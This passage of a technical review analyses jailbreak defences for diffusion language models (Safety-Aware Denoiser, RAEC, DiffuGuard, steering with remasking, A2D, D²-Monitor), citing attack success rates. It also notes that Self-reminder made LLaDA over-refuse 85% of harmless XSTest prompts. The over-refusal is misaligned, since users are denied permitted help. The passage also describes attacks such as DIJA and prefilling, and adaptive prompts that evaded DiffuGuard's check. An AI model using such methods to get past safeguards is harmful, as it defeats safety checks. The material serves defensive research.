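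Dividing by the length makes each match affect the average much less. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one extra match would otherwise multiply a reference's unnormalised score by about 50,000. After the division, the same match in a text of 128 tokens multiplies eˢ by only 1.09. Suppose a quarter of the response is visible, one reference matches all of it, and the other 999 references match none of it. The matching reference receives only about 1.5% of the total weight, so in the first quarter of a run the unsafe prediction stays close to a plain average of the whole negation set. Yusuf and colleagues write that references with mismatched tokens have near-zero weight, which is true of the strict kernel but not of the version they tested.

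The comparison also depends on exact positions. If a response repeats a reference word for word but adds one word at the beginning, every later word shifts by one position and most of the matches disappear. Because SAD averages each position separately, it also cannot represent which words go together, a limitation that Yusuf and colleagues suggest themselves. The unsafe prediction is thus closer to a table of which words are common at each position than to a judgement about the meaning of the response.

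### The estimate of beta and its decay

The odds in β* compare unsafe texts that fit the partial response with safe texts that fit. Calculating the safe half would mean comparing the partial response with nearly all of the training data at every step. Kim and colleagues therefore kept only the unsafe half and replaced everything else with a constant η, which the developer chooses. SAD does the same:

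β* ≈ η × β̂, where β̂ is the average of eˢ over the negation set

Kim and colleagues considered this reasonable because the unsafe half alone should follow the general trend of the odds, rising as the partial output becomes more like unsafe examples. That may hold when comparing two partial texts at the same noise level, but it does not hold from one step to the next, because the estimate still includes the probability of the masking pattern, which cancels in the exact odds.

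The published formulas show how β̂ changes over time. Assume a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, references as long as the response, and a linear schedule, so that αₜ equals r, the share of the response revealed so far. If none of the visible tokens match the references, then

β̂ = (rγ)^r × (1 − r)^(1 − r)

The table gives this value and two variants in which some or all of the visible tokens match every reference. These values were calculated for this report from the formulas and are not measurements by Yusuf and colleagues.

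| Share of response revealed | No matches | 10% match | All match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6.25% | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| 12.5% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 25% | 0.038 | 0.050 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.0022 | 0.0038 | 0.50 |

In the first column, the estimate falls by 96% in the first quarter of the run. A real response will match some references by chance, since words such as "the" are common, but a 10% match rate makes little difference. The last column is an extreme case that would require all the references to begin with the same words. If only one reference in 1,000 matches everything written so far, β̂ at the 25% point rises from 0.0381 to 0.0386.

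The estimate β̂ therefore falls as the model fills in tokens, almost regardless of what those tokens are. A response that opens with a stock phrase shared by many references would slow the decline, but β̂ would still fall to 0.57 by the 25% point even if the response matched every reference perfectly. The exact weight would normally rise if a response began to resemble unsafe text so closely.

At the first step, β̂ cannot depend on the response because there isn't one yet. Every reference has the same score, β̂ is 1, and the unsafe prediction is the average of the entire negation set. The prompt doesn't affect these quantities either, so a request for a recipe and a request for a weapon receive the same weight. Yusuf and colleagues deliberately ignore the prompt when they compare references with the response, so that one negation set can serve every request, including attacks nobody has anticipated.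 The prompt still affects the ordinary prediction, so the resulting change in probabilities varies between requests.

In the main jailbreak tests on LLaDA-Instruct, η was 2, so the weight at the first step was also 2. In the exact identity, a weight of 2 means two thirds of responses would be unsafe without guidance. That proportion may be about right under a strong attack, but it is much too high for everyday requests. By the time a quarter of the response is visible, the weight has fallen to about 0.08, which corresponds to an unsafe probability of 7%.

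### One update on a three-word vocabulary

SAD does not add the correction to the probabilities as the identity does. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and the model's ordinary prediction for a position is "calm" 30%, "cruel" 50% and "plain" 20%. The unsafe prediction is "calm" 10%, "cruel" 80% and "plain" 10%. With a weight of 2, the identity gives "cruel" a probability of

0.5 + 2 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.1

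which is impossible. The exact weight could never produce this. If two thirds of responses were unsafe and 80% of those had "cruel" in this position, the ordinary prediction for "cruel" would have to be at least 53%. The error appears because the weight and the unsafe prediction are separate estimates that need not be consistent with each other.

SAD avoids negative probabilities by correcting the logarithms:

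new log score = log(ordinary) + ηβ̂ × [log(ordinary) − log(unsafe)]

It then converts the scores back into probabilities that add up to 1. For a weight of 2, this means cubing each ordinary probability and dividing by the square of the unsafe one:

- "calm": 0.3³ / 0.1² = 2.7
- "cruel": 0.5³ / 0.8² = 0.195
- "plain": 0.2³ / 0.1² = 0.8

Dividing by the total, 3.695, gives 73%, 5% and 22%. "Cruel" was the most likely word and is now the least likely. The next table repeats the calculation with η = 2 and the values of β̂ for no matches. The two predictions stay the same, so only the weight changes.

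| Share of response revealed | Weight | "calm" | "cruel" | "plain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 73% | 5% | 22% |
| 12.5% | 0.35 | 39% | 38% | 23% |
| 25% | 0.08 | 32% | 47% | 21% |
| 50% | 0.004 | 30% | 50% | 20% |

Halfway through the run, SAD is still on but has almost no effect. The same correction that nearly eliminated "cruel" at the first step now changes the word's probability by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

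If a word never appears at a given position in the negation set, its unsafe probability there would be zero, and the logarithm of zero is not finite. SAD therefore mixes in a tiny probability for every word in the vocabulary. With 50,000 words, this minimum is two in a billion. As the formulas are written, the first steps can strongly favour words that are missing from the negation set, whether or not the common words they replace are harmful. For example, suppose a common word has an ordinary probability of 50% and appears at this position in 1% of the references, while a rare word has an ordinary probability of 0.1% and appears in none. Before the correction, the common word is 500 times as likely as the rare one. With a weight of 1, the correction makes the rare word 20 times as likely as the common one.

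### The algorithm and its guidance window

Before generation, the developer converts the negation set into tokens and chooses η and a guidance window. Each step of the run then goes as follows:

1. The network reads the prompt and the partial response and produces its ordinary prediction for every masked position.
2. If the step is inside the guidance window, SAD scores every reference against the partial response with the relaxed kernel and divides each log score by the reference's length.
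3. SAD averages the references, using these scores as weights, to obtain the unsafe prediction. It also averages eˢ to obtain β̂.
4. SAD applies the logarithmic correction with weight ηβ̂ at the masked positions. Outside the window the weight is 0, and the ordinary prediction stays unchanged.
5. The model's usual sampler draws candidates from the corrected prediction and commits some of them.

The method requires no extra runs of the network. Comparing the response with the references takes less compute than a run would, though guiding 64 of 256 steps still reduced LLaDA's speed by about 18%.

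SAD can also change the order in which LLaDA and Dream commit tokens, because Yusuf and colleagues pass the corrected prediction to these models' confidence-based samplers. In the three-word example, the highest probability at the position rises from 50% to 73%, so the sampler becomes more likely to commit that position early. Guidance may therefore make the samplers commit positions earlier where the model's prediction differs most from the negation set. MDLM commits positions in random order, so the correction affects only which words it chooses.

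Yusuf and colleagues justify the guidance window differently from β̂. They cite image research as the reason to switch SAD off after the early steps. Kim and colleagues, for example, found that their correction damaged images when they applied it near the end of a run. The correction pushes away from a weighted average of unsafe examples, which is a blurred picture, and this disturbs fine detail. In the jailbreak tests, SAD's window covers the first 18 of 64 steps.

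The decay of β̂ already concentrates SAD's weight in the early steps, so this window removes little. If none of the visible tokens match, about 95% of the total weight over a full run falls in the first quarter. β̂ is below 0.03 by the time the window closes after 18 steps.

This makes it hard to change when the method acts without also changing how strongly it acts. If a developer moves the window to the second half of the run and keeps η the same, the guidance starts about 450 times weaker than at the first step, so poor results would be weak evidence that late intervention cannot work. Changing η also changes the timing, because a larger η keeps the correction noticeable for longer. When half the response is visible, the weight is 0.004 with η = 2 but would be about 22 with η = 10,000, a value Yusuf and colleagues used for Dream in their follow-up paper, *The Tokens Strike Back*.

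The public code includes an optional gate, described in *Safe Denoiser for Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026), that reduces the correction when the prompt already seems to be leading to a safe response. By default, the main paper's experiments do not use the gate, so harmless requests receive the full correction.

### The gap between the identity and the method

The abstract of the SAD paper describes text moving towards "provably safe regions", which applies to the identity with exact predictions and the exact weight. Yusuf and colleagues state in their limitations discussion that practical SAD is "not a safety certificate", and they list the approximations that separate it from the theory: a learned model, a finite negation set, the relaxed kernel, a weight that omits the safe half of the odds, and guidance at only some of the steps. They give no bound on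 the resulting error, so a developer cannot work out in advance how much unsafe text will remain, or how large the negation set must be to keep that amount below a given level.

Omitting the safe half of the odds has the clearest consequences. Suppose a response begins "Here are some", which is common in both harmful and harmless answers. Its matches with the negation set raise β̂. In the exact odds, its matches with safe texts would largely cancel this increase. Yusuf and colleagues write that β̂ cannot distinguish a text that is close to the negation set from one "that is close to everything". They also say this omission is why a new η must be chosen for each model and negation set.

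The follow-up paper states that the correction at a single position is exact only if its strength equals the odds that the position is unsafe, given the partial text. Its method, SADDER, applies SAD's correction only at positions where the network's internal representation is closer to the average for harmful responses than to the average for safe ones. This makes the correction depend more on what the model is writing. However, the test gives a yes or no answer rather than a probability, so Yusuf and colleagues offer no guarantee for SADDER either. They also show that when corrections differ across positions, each position may be steered toward its own safe distribution, and these may not fit any single distribution over whole texts.

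Yusuf and colleagues suggest estimating the safe term in the odds from a modest set of safe references, or replacing β̂ with a calibrated probability that the text is unsafe. Either change would probably make the method less front-loaded. The weight would start near the odds for an average response, or for the particular prompt if the estimate accounted for it, and would rise only in runs that began to look unsafe.

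A strong weight at the start may still be useful in practice. The exact method can start with a weak one because its weight can grow without limit and rule out an unsafe ending at the last moment, as long as some safe ending still fits. An approximate method lacks this guarantee. If it detects the danger late, the sampler may already have committed the harmful words, and SAD can change only the positions that are still masked. Applying a strong weight before there is any evidence of danger reduces that risk, but it also applies the strongest correction to harmless requests.

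## Choosing, monitoring and reopening tokens during decoding

Four other defences go beyond the Safety-Aware Denoiser by responding to what the model predicts or writes, reopening committed tokens, or both. They act at different points in a run, so they also provide evidence about how much a defence can achieve in the early steps alone.

| Defence | What it changes | When it acts | Can it reopen committed tokens? |
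|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-Aware Early Commitment (Wang and colleagues) | Commits extra refusal words | First 8 steps | No |
| DiffuGuard (Li and colleagues) | Adds noise to the choice of tokens, then rewrites suspect text | Noise mostly early, rewriting after the first block | Yes |
| Adaptive steering and remasking (Lee and colleagues) | Shifts the network's internal representations, then rewrites suspect text | Every step, with one check after the first block | Yes |
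| A2D (Jeung and colleagues) | Retrains the model to stop when the text is harmful | Every step | No |

### Committing a refusal that persists

Wang and colleagues had found that refusal words often appear among a model's early predictions and then disappear before the sampler commits them. Refusal-Aware Early Commitment (RAEC) commits such a word while it is still there. It uses a list of refusal words and a list of ten compliance words, such as "sure", "here" and "step". During the first eight steps, it checks the first eight positions of the response for masked positions that meet three conditions:

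- The refusal words have a combined probability above the threshold from the persistence measurements (about 0.6% for LLaDA).
- This probability is at least 0.1 percentage points higher than that of the compliance words.
- At least one refusal word is among the ten most likely candidates.

If a position meets all three conditions for three steps in a row, RAEC commits the most likely refusal word there, in addition to the tokens the sampler chose. It can do this twice per response. The method needs no extra runs of the network.

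RAEC's thresholds are low enough that it can commit a word that the model gives a very low probability. Suppose the model gives "To" a probability of 60% at the first position, "sorry" 1%, and all the compliance words together 0.5%. "To" could easily begin harmful instructions, but it is not on the compliance list. If these probabilities persist and "sorry" is among the top ten candidates, RAEC commits "sorry".

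| Test prompts | LLaDA | LLaDA with RAEC | Dream | Dream with RAEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT with DIJA | 8.6% | 6.7% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| JailbreakBench with DIJA | 8% | 6% | 5% | 3% |
| HarmBench | 28.8% | 23.3% | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| HarmBench with DIJA | 40.5% | 34.0% | 26.5% | 12.8% |

ASR fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but most of the reductions were small. JailbreakBench has 100 prompts, so a drop from 8% to 6% means two fewer harmful responses. The HarmBench results are more convincing because HarmBench has 400 prompts. Under DIJA, the number of harmful responses fell from 162 to 136 for LLaDA and from 106 to 51 for Dream. LLaDA's ASR against PAIR fell from 48% to 36%.

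Wang and colleagues also tried different versions of RAEC on the 100 JailbreakBench prompts with DIJA. The ASR was 9% with random words in place of the refusal list and 12% with compliance words, compared with 8% for the unmodified model. The benefit therefore seems to come from the refusal words rather than from committing more tokens early.

The same tests varied the number of steps during which RAEC was active. Windows of 2, 4 and 8 steps gave ASRs of 5%, 5% and 6%, while windows of 16 and 64 steps gave 8%, the same as no defence. These results don't clearly show that acting early and then stopping works better, because the 2-step result doesn't fit the published algorithm. That algorithm acts only after a refusal signal has persisted for three steps, so it could never act within a 2-step window and should have matched the unmodified model at 8%. Either the code differs from the published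 algorithm, or the ASR can vary by about three points between runs, in which case the windows are indistinguishable. The comparison still suggests that keeping RAEC on for the whole run brings no large gain.

RAEC changed accuracy on school mathematics problems and news classification by half a point or less. A model is unlikely to predict refusal words on these tasks, so they are a weak test of unnecessary refusals. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would be a better test, especially because LLaDA's refusal list includes some common words.

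### Noise in the early choices

DiffuGuard begins by changing the order in which the sampler commits tokens. At an early step, a model may predict "Here" at one position and "Sorry" at another with slightly less confidence. The standard sampler commits "Here" first, which then makes "Sorry" less likely. Li and colleagues add noise to the ranking so that the less confident candidate sometimes comes first:

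score = (1 − α) × confidence + α × R

R is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each position. The weight α starts at 0.3 for LLaDA and 0.7 for Dream, then falls linearly to zero at the last step.

If two candidates have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and α starts at 0.3, the second candidate initially scores higher about 4.5% of the time. By step 16 of 64, α has fallen to 0.23 and the noise can no longer close the gap, so large changes in order are possible only in the first quarter of the run. If α starts at 0.7, the second candidate initially scores higher 38% of the time. The noise affects safe and harmful words alike, so it can help only if the confidence rule tends to favour harmful words, as Li and colleagues believe it does under jailbreak prompts.

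The table compares four selection rules on LLaDA, without the rest of DiffuGuard. The first three columns give the attack success rate (ASR) for WildJailbreak and for two attacks designed for diffusion models, and the last gives accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems.

| Selection rule | WildJailbreak | PAD | DIJA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 24.0% | 93.7% | 98.7% | 74.7% |
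| Random | 20.7% | 88.7% | 96.0% | 63.9% |
| Constant noise (α = 0.3) | 21.0% | 89.8% | 97.1% | 67.6% |
| Falling noise (α from 0.3 to 0) | 21.0% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 71.7% |

The last two rows compare falling noise, which is concentrated in the early steps, with noise kept at full strength throughout. Falling noise was just as effective on WildJailbreak and avoided more than half of the loss in mathematics accuracy, so late noise evidently damaged the text without making it safer.

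Both kinds of noise lowered the ASR by only three points on WildJailbreak, and neither had much effect on PAD or DIJA. More noise helps on WildJailbreak, where LLaDA's ASR fell to 14.6% when α started at 0.6. With that setting, its mathematics accuracy was 70.7%.

### Rewriting a finished response

The other half of DiffuGuard checks for an attack and rewrites the text if it finds one. The check compares two runs of the network, one on the user's original request and one on the full prompt, which may include text added by an attacker. Li and colleagues average the network's internal representations over all positions in each run and measure how far apart the two averages point:

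safety divergence = 1 − cosine similarity

The divergence is 0 when the averages point in the same direction. If it reaches 0.1, DiffuGuard masks a random 90% of the first block and has the model refill the masked positions in eight extra steps. The model cannot reuse the token that was previously at each position.

DiffuGuard makes this check after the first block, but the calculation uses only the prompt and the network's state at step 1, so it detects suspicious prompts rather than harmful responses. The check also requires a copy of the request without the attacker's additions. Researchers have this copy when they build attacks from a benchmark, but an online service receives only the full prompt.

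In the main tests on LLaDA, the 128-token response was a single block, so the repair started only after the response was complete. It reopened about 115 of the 128 tokens.

Li and colleagues report that DiffuGuard combined with Self-reminder, a system prompt instruction to decline unsafe requests, reduced the average ASR over six attacks and four models from 47.9% to 14.7%. DiffuGuard alone reduced the average to 27.8%, and the published results for Self-reminder alone average 33.1%.

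Removing DiffuGuard's two halves, the noise and the repair, in turn shows that they help against different attacks. The repair, which acts last, produced the largest reductions in ASR. Under DIJA, LLaDA's ASR was 51.9% with the full method, 51.9% without the noise and 98.1% without the repair. Under PAD, the figures were 59.6%, 63.1% and 90.0%. On WildJailbreak, the noise provided the entire benefit.

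How well the repair works depends on how much of the old response it leaves in place:

| Share of LLaDA's response reopened | Tokens left in place (approx.) | ASR, PAD | ASR, DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 128 | 90.0% | 98.1% |
| 75% | 32 | 88.1% | 63.3% |
| 85% | 19 | 79.2% | 57.9% |
| 90% | 13 | 59.6% | 51.9% |
| 95% | 6 | 30.8% | 26.5% |

Under PAD, reopening three quarters of the response had almost no effect. The 32 tokens left in place, scattered at random through the text, were apparently enough to lead the model back to a harmful answer. This is some of the strongest evidence that committed tokens constrain the rest of a response.

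Part of the improvement at the bottom of the table may come from responses that are harmless because they are incoherent. To fill 122 positions in eight steps, the model must commit about 15 tokens at a time instead of the usual two, and tokens predicted in parallel often do not fit together. The model must also avoid every token it had chosen before.

The check is also vulnerable to attackers who know how it works. Li and colleagues had another language model revise PAD prompts to keep the measured divergence low. The revised prompts raised the ASR from 24% to 66% for LLaDA and from 37% to 85% for Dream, even with Self-reminder on.

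### Steering at every step

Lee and colleagues found that signs of harm grow stronger as LLaDA fills in its first block. Their defence therefore recalculates its strength at every step instead of following a fixed schedule. It uses two directions in the network's internal representations, both estimated in advance from example texts.

The gating direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones while the response is still fully masked. At each step, the method averages the representations of the committed tokens and measures how far this average, s, extends along the gating direction. (At the first step, it uses the masked positions because there are no committed tokens.) The result determines the strength of the intervention:

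gate = (s − τ) / δ, limited to values between 0 and 1

Below the threshold τ, the method does nothing. The gate then rises steadily and reaches full strength at τ + δ.

The steering direction separates refusals from harmful answers to the same prompt. Lee and colleagues estimated it from responses with 30%, 50%, 70% or 80% of their tokens masked, so that it would work at different stages of a run. The method multiplies this direction by the gate and a fixed strength, then adds it to the representations at the masked positions. Unlike the Safety-Aware Denoiser, the method can steer more strongly as a run that started harmlessly becomes dangerous.

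After the first block, a quarter of the way through a 128-token response, a small classifier estimates whether the text is unsafe. If it flags the text, the sampler masks the whole block and 80% of the prompt, and the model rewrites both with steering still on. For LLaDA, the classifier would score a randomly chosen harmful state above a randomly chosen harmless one 98.8% of the time.

On JailbreakBench, LLaDA's average ASR over three attacks fell from 41.4% to 22.7%. The average hides large differences. A fixed adversarial text placed before the request succeeded 32.7% of the time without the defence and 0.7% with it, while DIJA still succeeded 63.4% of the time, down from 85.5%. Lee and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out which of them mattered under DIJA:

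| Version tested on LLaDA | ASR under DIJA |
|---|---|
| No defence | 85.5% |
| Steering at every step, no check or rewriting | 84.0% |
| Steering and rewriting, but the prompt stays intact | 82.0% |
| Check and rewriting, no steering | 73.5% |
| Full method | 63.4% |

Steering alone made almost no difference, even though it could be applied at every step. Rewriting the response helped little while the attacker's prompt remained in place. In a related test, the attack success rate fell from 77.9% to 26.5% as the share of the prompt masked rose from 60% to 100%, at which point the model no longer has a request to answer.

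Masking the prompt can also make answers worse in ways that refusal rates do not measure, because after a false alarm the model responds to a request that it has partly invented. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, LLaDA's refusals rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.5% to 73.0%. The defence added about 20% to the computation for a response. Repeating the check after every block doubled this overhead and lowered the attack success rate under DIJA from 59.3% to 52.6%.

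On Dream, the average ASR on JailbreakBench fell only from 18.5% to 17.3%, and Self-reminder alone did better, at 15.8%. These averages are too imprecise to support a difference of one or two points, because they combine the verdicts of two judges that disagreed widely. For undefended Dream under DIJA, one judge rated 64% of the responses harmful and the other 7%.

### Conflicting results for DiffuGuard

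Lee and colleagues also tested DiffuGuard on JailbreakBench, where it lowered LLaDA's average ASR from 41.4% to 33.5% but raised Dream's from 18.5% to 42.2%. Li and colleagues, who designed DiffuGuard, had instead found that it lowered Dream's average ASR over their own six attacks from 34.9% to 7.6%.

The quality of the text may explain part of the conflict. In tests by Lee and colleagues, between 68% and 97% of Dream's responses with DiffuGuard were broken, meaning they were empty, repeated the same token or contained tokens that were neither English words nor numbers. Without the defence, the share was never above 7%. Li and colleagues instructed their judge to count irrelevant filler as safe if it contained no harmful details. If the repair produced similar text in their tests, the judge would have counted much of it as a success. Lee and colleagues' judges may have treated garbled text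 more severely.

The results for harmless tasks conflict too. Li and colleagues found that DiffuGuard lowered LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K by three points, while Lee and colleagues measured a drop from 82.5% to 12.7% on LLaDA and no change on Dream. Lee and colleagues say they used the default settings, but the size of the gap between the two LLaDA results suggests that the groups ran the method differently. The repair may have been rewriting LLaDA's mathematics answers, though neither paper reports how often it was active.

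The tests also show a drawback of Self-reminder, which DiffuGuard needed to reach 14.7%. With a nearly identical instruction, LLaDA refused 85% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 11.5% without it. Li and colleagues had checked for unnecessary refusals with 500 ordinary harmless requests, which are much less likely than XSTest prompts to be refused.

### Training the model to stop at any point

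A2D addresses the weakness that Jeung and colleagues had measured in aligned models, which resist a harmful response less once part of it is in place. They take a harmful response, mask a randomly chosen share of its tokens, from almost 0% to 100%, and train the model to predict an end-of-text token at every masked position. All masking rates are equally likely, so training includes as many nearly finished harmful responses as nearly empty ones.

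To keep the model from stopping everywhere, the training data also includes safe responses, some of them to harmful prompts, whose original words the model learns to restore as usual. Training takes the same computation per example as ordinary fine-tuning, and generation takes no more than before.

An end-of-text token suits this purpose because it can go anywhere, whereas "I'm sorry" makes sense at the start of a response but not between two halves of an instruction. In principle, any fixed symbol could serve. In tests, "the", "claim" and a symbol the model had never seen reduced harmful responses nearly as well, but accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was between 55% and 61%, compared with 63% for the end-of-text token. Models already produce that token often, as padding after short answers, so the new use probably interferes less with what they have learned.

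The researchers compared A2D with two other ways of training LLaDA on data from the same family of safety datasets. Refusal training teaches the model to produce a full refusal to each harmful prompt. Preference training teaches it to favour a safe response over a harmful one. The average in the last column also includes plain harmful requests.

| Training | PAIR | ReNeLLM (disguised requests) | Prefilling (compliant opening) | DIJA | Average |
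|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 77.5% | 56.5% | 69.6% | 82.9% | 60.2% |
| Refusal training | 65.4% | 41.7% | 65.8% | 79.6% | 51.5% |
| Preference training | 32.3% | 19.2% | 9.0% | 45.0% | 21.6% |
| A2D | 12.3% | 16.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 6.8% |

Refusal training masks parts of refusals, so it never trains the model to respond when harmful text is already present. Preference training includes partly masked harmful responses, because it lowers their probability, and its results fall in between. The methods differ most under prefilling and DIJA, which both insert some of the text in advance. This supports the idea that the partial texts used in training matter, although the methods also differ in other ways.

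A2D's protection held across five decoding orders. It kept LLaDA's ASR under DIJA at or below 1.3% with every order, though ASR under PAIR ranged from 8.8% to 22.5% and was highest with left-to-right decoding. In the most extreme test, the model was given a harmful response with only one sentence missing, and it almost never filled that sentence in. This was a late intervention, since nearly all the text was already fixed.

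A2D stops the model from adding harmful text but does not remove any that is already there. If a response turns harmful halfway through, the user still sees the first half.

The training had little effect on LLaDA's general knowledge or mathematics, and its coding scores rose slightly. None of the three models trained with A2D refused any XSTest prompts. A harder test used 70 long prompts that appear dangerous but are not. LLaDA answered 56% of these before the training and 47% afterwards, while LLaDA-1.5 improved from 46% to 54%. Each change amounts to only six prompts.

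The method can also extend shallow resistance in left-to-right models. In a simple adaptation, Jeung and colleagues trained two such models to predict the end-of-text token after a harmful beginning. The average attack success rate over four attacks fell from 27% to 4% for Qwen-2.5 and from 34% to 15% for Llama-3.1.

Other researchers also train on intermediate states. Xie and colleagues use reinforcement learning to make models produce refusals in the middle of a response. *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* proposes Recovery Alignment, which trains a model to return to a safe response when compliant text is already in place.

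### Monitoring across steps

A diffusion model processes the whole response at every step, so a monitor can take many readings from one run. *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine these readings with little compute. It uses a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the network's internal representations whether a case is unsafe.

D²-Monitor finds that a probe is most likely to be wrong when its estimates are repeatedly close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, which the paper calls hesitation. Suppose a probe gives probabilities of 48%, 53%, 47% and 51% over four steps in one run, and 90%, 94%, 93% and 95% in another. The first run has four near-ties and the second has none. When the number of near-ties passes a threshold, D²-Monitor activates a larger and more accurate probe. Most runs never reach the threshold, so the average computation stays low.

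Liu and colleagues tested the method on four diffusion models and three datasets. It balanced accuracy and efficiency better than eight other monitors and used at most 850,000 parameters, compared with 8 billion in LLaDA.

*D²-Monitor* trains its probe on labels that describe the prompts, so a harmful request counts as unsafe whether the model refuses or answers it. The results therefore measure how well the monitor recognises dangerous requests, not how well it predicts dangerous responses. Hesitation in the probe also does not necessarily mean that the model's response is undecided. The probe may waver over a strangely worded request even though the model would refuse it every time and the committor for refusal is close to 1 throughout.

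With A2D, the probability of the end-of-text token serves as a warning signal, so no separate probe is needed. Jeung and colleagues used this probability to reject requests at the first step. They read it only at the first position of the response, since a short, harmless reply such as "okay" would also be followed by end-of-text tokens. When they rejected every request with a probability above 90%, LLaDA-1.5 declined a set of 520 harmful prompts six times faster than before and refused 1.6% of XSTest prompts. With a threshold of 80%, it was 19 times faster but refused more harmless prompts.

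The response is blank at the first step, so A2D's signal at that step depends entirely on the prompt, as does DiffuGuard's check. A2D's signal at later steps and the first-block classifier of Lee and colleagues can use evidence from the response.

### Whether acting early is enough

Two of these experiments compare an early intervention with the same intervention over the whole run. On WildJailbreak, decreasing noise protected LLaDA as well as constant noise did, and RAEC showed no visible gain from a longer window. Both results support the claim that a developer can switch an intervention off after the early steps and lose little. But these interventions were weak, so the early and continuous versions may have matched because neither did much.

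Methods that neither reopen text nor retrain the model had limited effect on attacks designed for diffusion models. Noise lowered LLaDA's ASR under DIJA by less than one point, and steering at every step lowered it by 1.5 points. RAEC did somewhat better, but against a version of the attack that succeeded much less often even without any defense. The argument for intervening in early steps depends on the response starting out blank. DIJA and PAD supply some of the text before decoding begins, so even the first step may be too late to prevent a harmful beginning.

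DiffuGuard's repair had a much larger effect on LLaDA even though it began after the last step. This is consistent with the idea that early steps matter most, because masking 90% or 95% of a response's tokens again returns it to the state of an early step, and the extra steps that follow effectively restart generation. Lee and colleagues' method also masks most of the prompt. In both cases, the repair worked best when it removed nearly everything that could guide the model back to its previous answer.

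A2D withheld a single harmful sentence when all the surrounding text was fixed, without reopening any tokens. This result is harder to reconcile with the view that later steps determine only the wording. Late steps can therefore change whether a response contains harmful material if the model's training has prepared it for them.

None of the four papers tests whether A2D needs to act late when the response starts blank. A researcher could find out by using the retrained model for the first quarter of each run and the original model for the rest, then repeating with the order reversed.

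## When to apply guidance in image and text diffusion

Developers mostly use guidance in diffusion models to make an image or text follow its prompt more closely, and several studies of its timing recommend keeping it weak at the start of a run. Safety researchers often recommend strong guidance at the start instead. According to *The Tokens Strike Back*, guidance away from unsafe examples must be strong early and fade later, or it degrades the output. The paper supports this claim only with citations to work on image models.

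### Classifier-free guidance

The standard method is classifier-free guidance, which Zhou and colleagues also used to measure commitment horizons. During training, the developer removes the prompt from some examples at random, so that one network learns to make predictions both with and without it. During generation, the sampler combines the two:

guided probability ∝ (probability with prompt)^w × (probability without prompt)^(1 − w)

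At w = 0 the model ignores the prompt, and at w = 1 it follows the prompt normally. Higher values exaggerate the prompt's influence. Some papers, including the one by Zhou and colleagues, start the scale one lower, so their w = 0 is w = 1 here.

Suppose the next word has a 60% chance of being "basil" and a 40% chance of being "mint" with the prompt, but 20% and 80% without it. At w = 2, "basil" gets 0.6²/0.2 = 1.8 and "mint" gets 0.4²/0.8 = 0.2. Dividing by the total of 2 gives 90% and 10%. Image models apply the same idea to their noise estimates, multiplying the difference the prompt makes by w.

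Rojas, Lai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* that the second prediction does not have to come from a model without its prompt. If it is the unsafe prediction from a negation set, and w is 1 + ηβ̂, the formula becomes the Safety-Aware Denoiser's correction. The theory of guidance schedules is therefore relevant to safety guidance, although it mainly addresses output quality.

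### How guidance speeds up unmasking

Rojas and colleagues began with the simplest case, a text of one token. They studied samplers that unmask each position at a certain rate, so that the noise schedule determines only the average number of tokens per step. With constant guidance, such a sampler ends with exactly the guided probabilities, but it unmasks the token sooner than it would without guidance.

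The reason is the total in the basil example, which was 2 before the division. Call this total Z. Earlier methods multiplied the unmasking rate by Z as well as changing the choice of word. With a linear noise schedule, the probability that the token is still masked when a share r of the run remains is r^Z. For the basil example, this gives:

| Guidance strength w | Z | Probability of "basil" | Still masked after a quarter of the run | Still masked halfway |
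|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 90% | 56% | 25% |
| 3 | 5.5 | 98% | 21% | 2% |

He, Rojas and Tao (2025) prove in *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* that Z is at least 1 when guidance is on and grows exponentially with w. In the example, Z roughly triples with each further unit of w, because the prompt makes "basil" three times as likely.

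Fast unmasking would do no harm if the sampler could take infinitely many steps. When steps are limited, it makes the sampler commit many tokens in the same early step, before any of them can influence the others. Rojas and colleagues propose dividing by Z before setting the rate, a one-line code change. Guidance then affects which word the sampler chooses but not how fast it unmasks tokens.

The GenEval benchmark checks whether pictures contain the objects, colours and numbers in the prompt. Meissonic, a masked model that generates pictures as sequences of tokens, scored 44.7 with the correction and 19.9 without it at a guidance strength of w = 9. Show-o, a similar model, scored 63.4 with it and 44.0 without it at w = 8. The correction matters less when guidance is mild, and at w = 3 Meissonic did slightly better without it. LLaDA-Instruct also solved more competition mathematics problems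 with the correction at every guidance strength tested.

This flaw explains some of the harm from strong early guidance, but it probably does not affect the Safety-Aware Denoiser, which already converts its corrected scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual samplers for LLaDA and Dream also commit a set number of tokens per step, so guidance can change the order in which tokens are committed but not the speed.

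### A formula for two tokens

With two tokens, the sampler's output no longer exactly matches the distribution given by the guidance formula. He et al. trace this to the sampler's use of one-word predictions. Suppose that, with the prompt, a model writes "black coffee" or "green tea" with equal probability. Without the prompt, it writes "black coffee" 10% of the time, "black cats" 40% and "green tea" 50%. With w = 2, applying the formula to whole phrases gives "black coffee" a probability of 83%.

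If the sampler reveals the first word first, however, guidance has no effect, because "black" and "green" are equally likely with and without the prompt, and the probability of "black coffee" stays at 50%. If the sampler reveals the second word first, guidance strongly favours "coffee" and raises the probability to 83%. With a random order, the average is 67%. The effect of guidance on masked text therefore depends on the order in which the sampler reveals words as well as on guidance strength.

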